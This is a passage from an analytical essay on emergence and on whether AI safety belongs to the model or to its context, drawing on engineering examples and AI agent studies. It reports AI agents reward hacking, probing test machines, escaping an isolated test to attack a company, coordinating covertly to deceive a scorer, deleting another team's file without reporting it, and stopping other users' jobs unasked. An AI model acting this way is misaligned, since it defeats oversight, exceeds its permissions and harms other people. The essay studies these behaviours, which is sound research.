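Even weight seems emergent if the system's boundary is wide enough. If the system consists of an aircraft and the Earth, the aircraft's weight is the pull between two components, and neither has it alone. Ryan says that emergent properties cannot come from simple addition, but this doesn't exclude weight, because the pull depends on the product of the two masses. He accepts a similar example, the smell of ammonia, which he treats as a relation between the gas and receptors in the nose. On his definition, the boundary reply succeeds too easily, because it makes almost any dependence on surroundings emergent.

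A sceptic might say that "emergent" now means only "not settled by the parts we chose". Rushby (2013) comes close to this view in *On Emergent Misbehavior And How MILS Could Help*, where he writes that qualities are emergent until we learn how to explain them. Traffic jams look emergent in a model that leaves out how drivers behave in a crowd. If we add a rule that faster cars in heavy traffic cannot overtake and must brake, we can explain the jams. Rushby adds that an emergent quality need not be unpredictable, since chemists had good theories before quantum mechanics explained why those theories worked.

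Ryan can answer part of this. Suppose someone puts both points from the secret-sharing method in an envelope and calls the envelope a single component. That component contains the secret, but it still takes two points to reveal it. Ryan would say that the secret is still emergent, and that if we attributed it to a whole roomful of envelopes, we only chose too large a system. Once we have chosen a property, the smallest set of things that has it doesn't depend on how we label them.

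A more useful distinction is whether the environment reacts to the system. A manufacturer can describe a processor's dependence on the weather with a maximum air temperature, because the weather does not react to the processor. This is harder for two trading agents that respond to each other's orders, because an assumption about one agent's environment has to describe how the other will react. Engineers then have to study the two together, which is what Leveson thinks emergence requires.

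This distinction doesn't depend on where anyone draws the system's boundary. Pedestrians who jump out of a robot's way are outside the robot, but an engineer has to study how they and the robot react to each other. An aircraft's seats are part of it, but for many purposes the engineer needs to know only their weight and position.

### New parts and new places

Engineers have to repeat a safety analysis whenever somebody combines parts in a new way, even in the same environment, if the danger comes from interactions, or whenever the system moves to a new environment, even with the same parts, if the danger comes from the surroundings. Moving a component into a new system, as with the Ariane unit, changes both its interactions and its surroundings, so it requires a new analysis under either explanation.

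McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, compare "upstream" safety with "downstream" safety, which is traditional safety engineering and assesses a product where people will use it. In their example, a humanoid robot in a care home may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers should limit the force it can use. In a factory, the robot mainly endangers maintenance staff, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

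"Upstream" safety concerns general-purpose AI models. Developers test whether a model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, mostly without considering a particular setting. Dobbe would say that such tests cannot show that a model is safe. They can still help people assess a particular use of the model, just as a toxicity figure helps people assess a particular use of cyanide.

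Some upstream safety cases go further and make an "inability" argument, which is meant to show that a model could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. This is close to claiming that a foam block is safe everywhere. McDermid and colleagues question how strong such an argument can be when nobody fully understands how the model works internally.

The car industry has a similar idea, a "safety element out of context", which engineers analyse before they know which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues discuss a flat electric motor that one of them advised on. A car might have a motor for each wheel, a motor for each front wheel and one on the rear axle, or motors only at the back. They found that allowing for all these arrangements was more complex than analysing an actual car.

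Engineers who move a self-driving car from France to Germany have to ask whether the road signs differ, whether similar signs have the same meaning, and whether they are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them. Upstream researchers call the general problem "distributional shift", meaning that the conditions of use differ from those in the training data. McDermid and colleagues suggest using such general categories as prompts in a downstream analysis of whether the differences could cause a crash.

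Combining AI models can create a new danger even if the setting stays the same. If a developer uses one model to check whether another is safe, and both learned from the same data, they may share weaknesses, and the checker may miss the very mistakes the other makes. Testing each model separately would not show how often they fail together.

Engineers have better-established methods for some of these problems than for others. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy asks engineers to prevent unsafe interactions between components, but in its *2.2.3 Controlling interactions between components*, the entry on how to demonstrate this is "To be determined". In *Compositional Certification*, Rushby knew of no stringent certification regime that endorsed building the case for a whole system from separate cases for its parts. The US aviation regulator did certify engines and propellers separately from aircraft,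 which suggests that separate approval can work for some components if engineers understand well enough how those components affect the rest of the system.

McDermid and colleagues propose a modular safety case, with separate arguments for the general-purpose model, for a version adapted to a particular purpose, and for the larger system that uses it. If a hospital adopted a system designed for a bank, engineers might keep some of the evidence about the model but would need a new argument about the system. The acceptable failure rate could also change. Traditional targets may allow one unsafe failure in a million operations, whereas attempts to bypass the safeguards of the AI models discussed in the paper succeeded tens of per cent of the time. McDermid and colleagues say that whether this is acceptable depends on the context of use, which upstream frameworks largely leave out.

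## What tests of AI models and agent teams show

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, we can't meaningfully ask whether a model is safe until we have specified a context. They reject the assumption, made by developers who test a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen a use for it, that at least some of its safety belongs to the model. Their claim is the objection's first premise applied to AI. Experiments can test it unusually well because researchers can run exact copies of a model in different settings.

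### Whether safety belongs to the model

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is a phishing email, which might tell someone that a deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment. The text could come from any office, and only the attachment is malicious. A model that writes the email never sees the attachment, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They conclude that the main defences against misuse have to lie outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming mail.

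Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about biological weapons. Most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are about biology in general, so the only way to guarantee that a model never helps one is to have it refuse all bioengineering requests. Current models do resist most open requests. On a benchmark by the AI security company Gray Swan, a single attempt to trick OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra into helping with biological weapons succeeds 2.9% of the time. But that result doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about requests that look innocent and need no trick.

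The essay is mainly about misuse, and it describes its argument as weaker for accidents and for models that cheat on their tasks. It also accepts that some content is bad whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. It originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but dropped them after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the picture has consented. The correction was right, because consent depends on facts outside the image. With sexual images of children, the standard counts the image itself as a loss, even if nothing further happens.

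In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or the setting where people use it. He thought blanket statements ruling out either kind were unhelpful.

This claim is about where to intervene and is compatible with the first premise. A gun's danger depends on who is nearby, but unloading the gun is still a good way to reduce it. Likewise, Narayanan and Kapoor need a further argument to get from "safety depends on context" to "defences belong outside the model". They give one for phishing, arguing that the model lacks the information it would need.

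O'Keefe's side has a stronger case when nobody asked for the harm. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is a model that can act, for instance by running programs or sending messages.) About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. A more secure test environment might have prevented this, but so might models less inclined to cheat.

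Narayanan and Kapoor have since extended their view in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", which treats AI as comparable to electricity (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). In a later defence of the essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading relies on "a single chokepoint", whereas resilience spreads defences across society. This is a reason to have several defences, one of which could be a well-trained model.

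### The same behaviour in different circumstances

*CASE-Bench* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, puts the same requests into different contexts and collects people's judgements about whether a model should answer. The context substantially affected those judgements. For instance, people might want a model to answer a question about fatal doses of a painkiller from a hospital pharmacist but not from someone who has just described feeling suicidal.

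Such judgements are evidence about what people consider safe, and only indirectly about how likely anyone is to be harmed. People can also lie about their circumstances. A model that answers everyone who claims to be a pharmacist may be safe on a hospital's internal network, where only staff can log in, but unsafe on a public website.

One example from Gray Swan's tests doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a request. An agent had to free up space in a build cache, which stores files so that programmers don't have to generate them again. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. If the other team had already abandoned the file, the same deletion would probably have counted as doing the job. An agent that didn't check who was using the file could behave identically in both cases.

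That proviso matters because a careful agent would check, so its behaviour would differ between the two cases and no loss would occur in either. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where the model cannot get the relevant facts, as with the phishing attachment. An agent with access to a company's files can often find those facts, and whether it checks depends partly on the model.

### Different models in the same scenarios

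Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, tests different models on the same scenarios. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, or cheating to pass the check that determines success. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios several times each and calculated the share of runs in which the agent cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, Faisal reports 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

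The smaller differences may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs (confidence interval 1.2% to 7.8%), so we can't be sure it is better than Gemini 4 Neon. But sampling error could hardly explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%. Every model faced the same scenarios, so differences between the models must account for most of that gap.

The tracker is therefore good evidence that safety depends partly on the model itself. A strong tendency to cheat seems to be an inherent hazard, like a full chemical tank.

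The property *cheats in less than 1% of runs in these 25 scenarios* is intrinsic or nearly so, because every perfect copy of GPT-6.2 Astra has the same chance of cheating in them. It is like a processor's property of being safe *if operated in Belgium*. Whether a particular copy is safe where somebody is now using it also depends on the tasks its users give it, which may be unlike any of the 25.

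Instructions can also change how often a model cheats. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges under three sets of instructions. With no warning against cheating, the models cheated in 33.0% of runs, for example by looking up published solutions. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviours and the penalty of automatic failure, cut the rate to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when told not to. Across all the models, cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the computers that ran the test.

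The interpretation of this result depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the model alone, its instructions are part of the environment, and the experiment shows that its tendency to cheat in practice is extrinsic. If the system includes the instructions, Kouremetis compared three systems that differ internally. Engineers can draw the boundary either way, but a company that buys a model because of its score should know which instructions the testers used.

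A low cheating score also doesn't show that a model is safe in other ways. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A buyer whose agents read customers' emails might care most about prompt injection, while one whose agents write code that nobody checks might care most about cheating, so the two could reasonably rank the same models differently. This illustrates the objection's second premise, since the buyers are weighing different losses, although they also plan to use the models in different environments.

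### One agent or a team

These comparisons provide little evidence about emergence because they test one agent at a time. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model and doing the same job.

One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and missing a case is fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost down to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis and the cost target leaves enough money to treat only 14. A program that meets the cost target therefore misses at least half of the sepsis patients, and the agents have to decide how far to exceed that target.

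The single agent received the whole task. In the team, a project manager divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who shared a workspace but could not message each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 and 35 points with two other models, and about 5 points and 1 point with the remaining two.

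In a second task, the agents wrote a program to recommend news articles and had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. So neither a model's safety when working alone nor its gap on the other task was a good guide to how safely it would work in a team.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it if they did notice. Averaged across models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. When the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program,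 found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

This is suggestive, but attempts to fix missed cases are so closely related to the final score that it isn't surprising they predict it. A Claude model also classified the behaviour after seeing each run's outcome, although it had to support every classification with a quotation. On the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All five models were Claude models, so other companies' models might behave differently.

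The remedies give more direct evidence, because the researchers changed the teams and measured the results. Group chats and peer code review did not reliably help. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety document for the whole team and put one coder in charge of the finished program's safety, with permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of single agents, which suggests that the coders already had the ability to write a safe program.

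*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people and compete for something scarce. It compared a team, in which each user has an agent, with a coordinator, one agent serving everyone. The agents shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code before a deadline, a clinic's fully booked calendar, or a group order or booking. At the clinic, the agents had to get an urgent patient an appointment in time and rebook the patient who lost theirs. The table gives results for teams whose agents could communicate. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible, and the last two show how often the clinic's agents succeeded for both patients.

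| Task | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, facts given in one call | 83.3% | 71.1% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 84.6% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |

Most of these results concern performance more than safety, since nobody is hurt when a computing job doesn't finish. The clinic comes closest to a safety test, but its patients are simulated. The teams' failures still matter for safety, because agents that could each handle an individual request often produced a poor result for the group.

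The computing budget test also shows how much a judgment of safety depends on the standard used. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between about four and seven times per episode. Episodes with such interference usually had higher scores than other episodes of the same scenario, because the score measured only the total value of the finished work. A manager who wants the most important jobs done might be pleased with that result, but a researcher whose experiment was stopped would judge it by a different standard.

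### Emergence or a changed environment

A critic of emergence could say that both studies only moved an agent into a new environment. A coder in the sepsis team has a smaller assignment than the single agent, and eight other agents might handle whatever it leaves undone. If it behaves differently, that is no more mysterious than the failure of the Ariane 4 inertial unit on Ariane 5.

The critic is probably right about part of the sepsis result. The coders could not talk to each other, so the gap did not come from conversation among them. Each coder was also following instructions to write one module, and a person given the same assignment might not test the whole program either.

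But a coder's colleagues are also part of the team, so the coder depends on something outside itself but inside the team. Each agent can therefore be responding to its environment while the danger arises from interaction among the agents. We still don't know whether adding up the individual responses would give the group's result.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents that each have one job to place with either of two resources. One resource can take six jobs and the other can take two, so the group can complete at most eight. In one experiment, the agents saw a record of an earlier success, and in all 24 repetitions every agent chose the larger resource, so the group completed only six jobs. If each agent had independently chosen the larger resource three times out of four and the smaller one otherwise, the group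 would have completed about 7.4 jobs on average.

The researchers estimated how often agents made each choice in a given situation, and used these frequencies to predict how many jobs a new batch of agents would complete, assuming they chose independently. The predictions accounted for the average loss, though the test did not cover every pattern in the agents' joint choices. So the loss seems to come mostly from many copies of a model responding in the same way to the same information. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports that agents given the same forecast about other drivers also tended to react in the same way, and that the group did badly although the agents never communicated.

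These agents resemble the two trading agents that send orders at a steady rate and together overload an exchange. Anyone who knows how one agent responds, how many copies there are and what the capacity is can work out the result, so the overload is emergent by Wimsatt's conditions but not by Bedau's definition.

In other tests, the agents do affect each other. In the clinic scenario, Paliskara and colleagues compared teams that could send messages with teams that could not. Both kinds of team could read the same patient notes and calendar. On the episodes that both completed, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81.0% of the time without messages and 69.5% with them. In the computing budget scenario, messages instead raised the score of Opus 5 teams from 7% to 30% of the best possible. The model and the scenarios were the same in each comparison, so the differences must come from what the agents told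 each other.

Larger teams were also less active. When the number of agents sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%, or from between two and three active agents per team to fewer than two. The larger teams faced different scenarios, which may explain some of the drop. Still, it would be hard to predict this result by studying a single agent and scaling up.

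*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of one agent changing another's behavior. It reports 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it still cheated.

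The agents then moved to a new problem with no record of anyone's work. Those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had seen an empty record. Since both groups now had the same surroundings, the difference must have been inside the agents, presumably in the text they had already read, so part of their earlier environment had become part of them.

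Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. We can describe each step as an agent responding to what it saw, but its response then becomes part of what the next agent sees. How far cheating spreads therefore depends on which agents are connected. This violates Wimsatt's conditions, because rearranging the same agents could change the result.

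An experiment on the sepsis teams could separate these explanations. Researchers could record everything one coder receives, including its instructions and the files its colleagues produce, and replay it to a new copy of the model with no live colleagues. The Ariane investigators did something similar with the inertial unit's software. If the copy neglects the finished program as often as the original did, the coder's inputs are enough to explain its behaviour.

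The researchers would next have to predict the whole team's result from many such replays. They could start by assuming that the coders choose independently, as with the nine agents and two resources. If this predicted how many sepsis patients real teams miss, the gap would come from copies responding alike to a divided task. If it failed, they could let each simulated response change what the other agents received at the next step. If only this second method predicted the misses, that would show that the danger depends on interaction. The danger would also be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense if nobody could find it without running the steps, and engineers would then have to test the team itself.

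If even the second prediction failed, it would most likely be because the replays had left something out, such as the order in which files arrived. Strong emergence would be worth considering only if the prediction still failed with complete information about the agents and their inputs, and neither study of agent teams suggests that it would. The safety lead's success is evidence against strong emergence, since the researchers chose it to counter a particular failure that they could describe.
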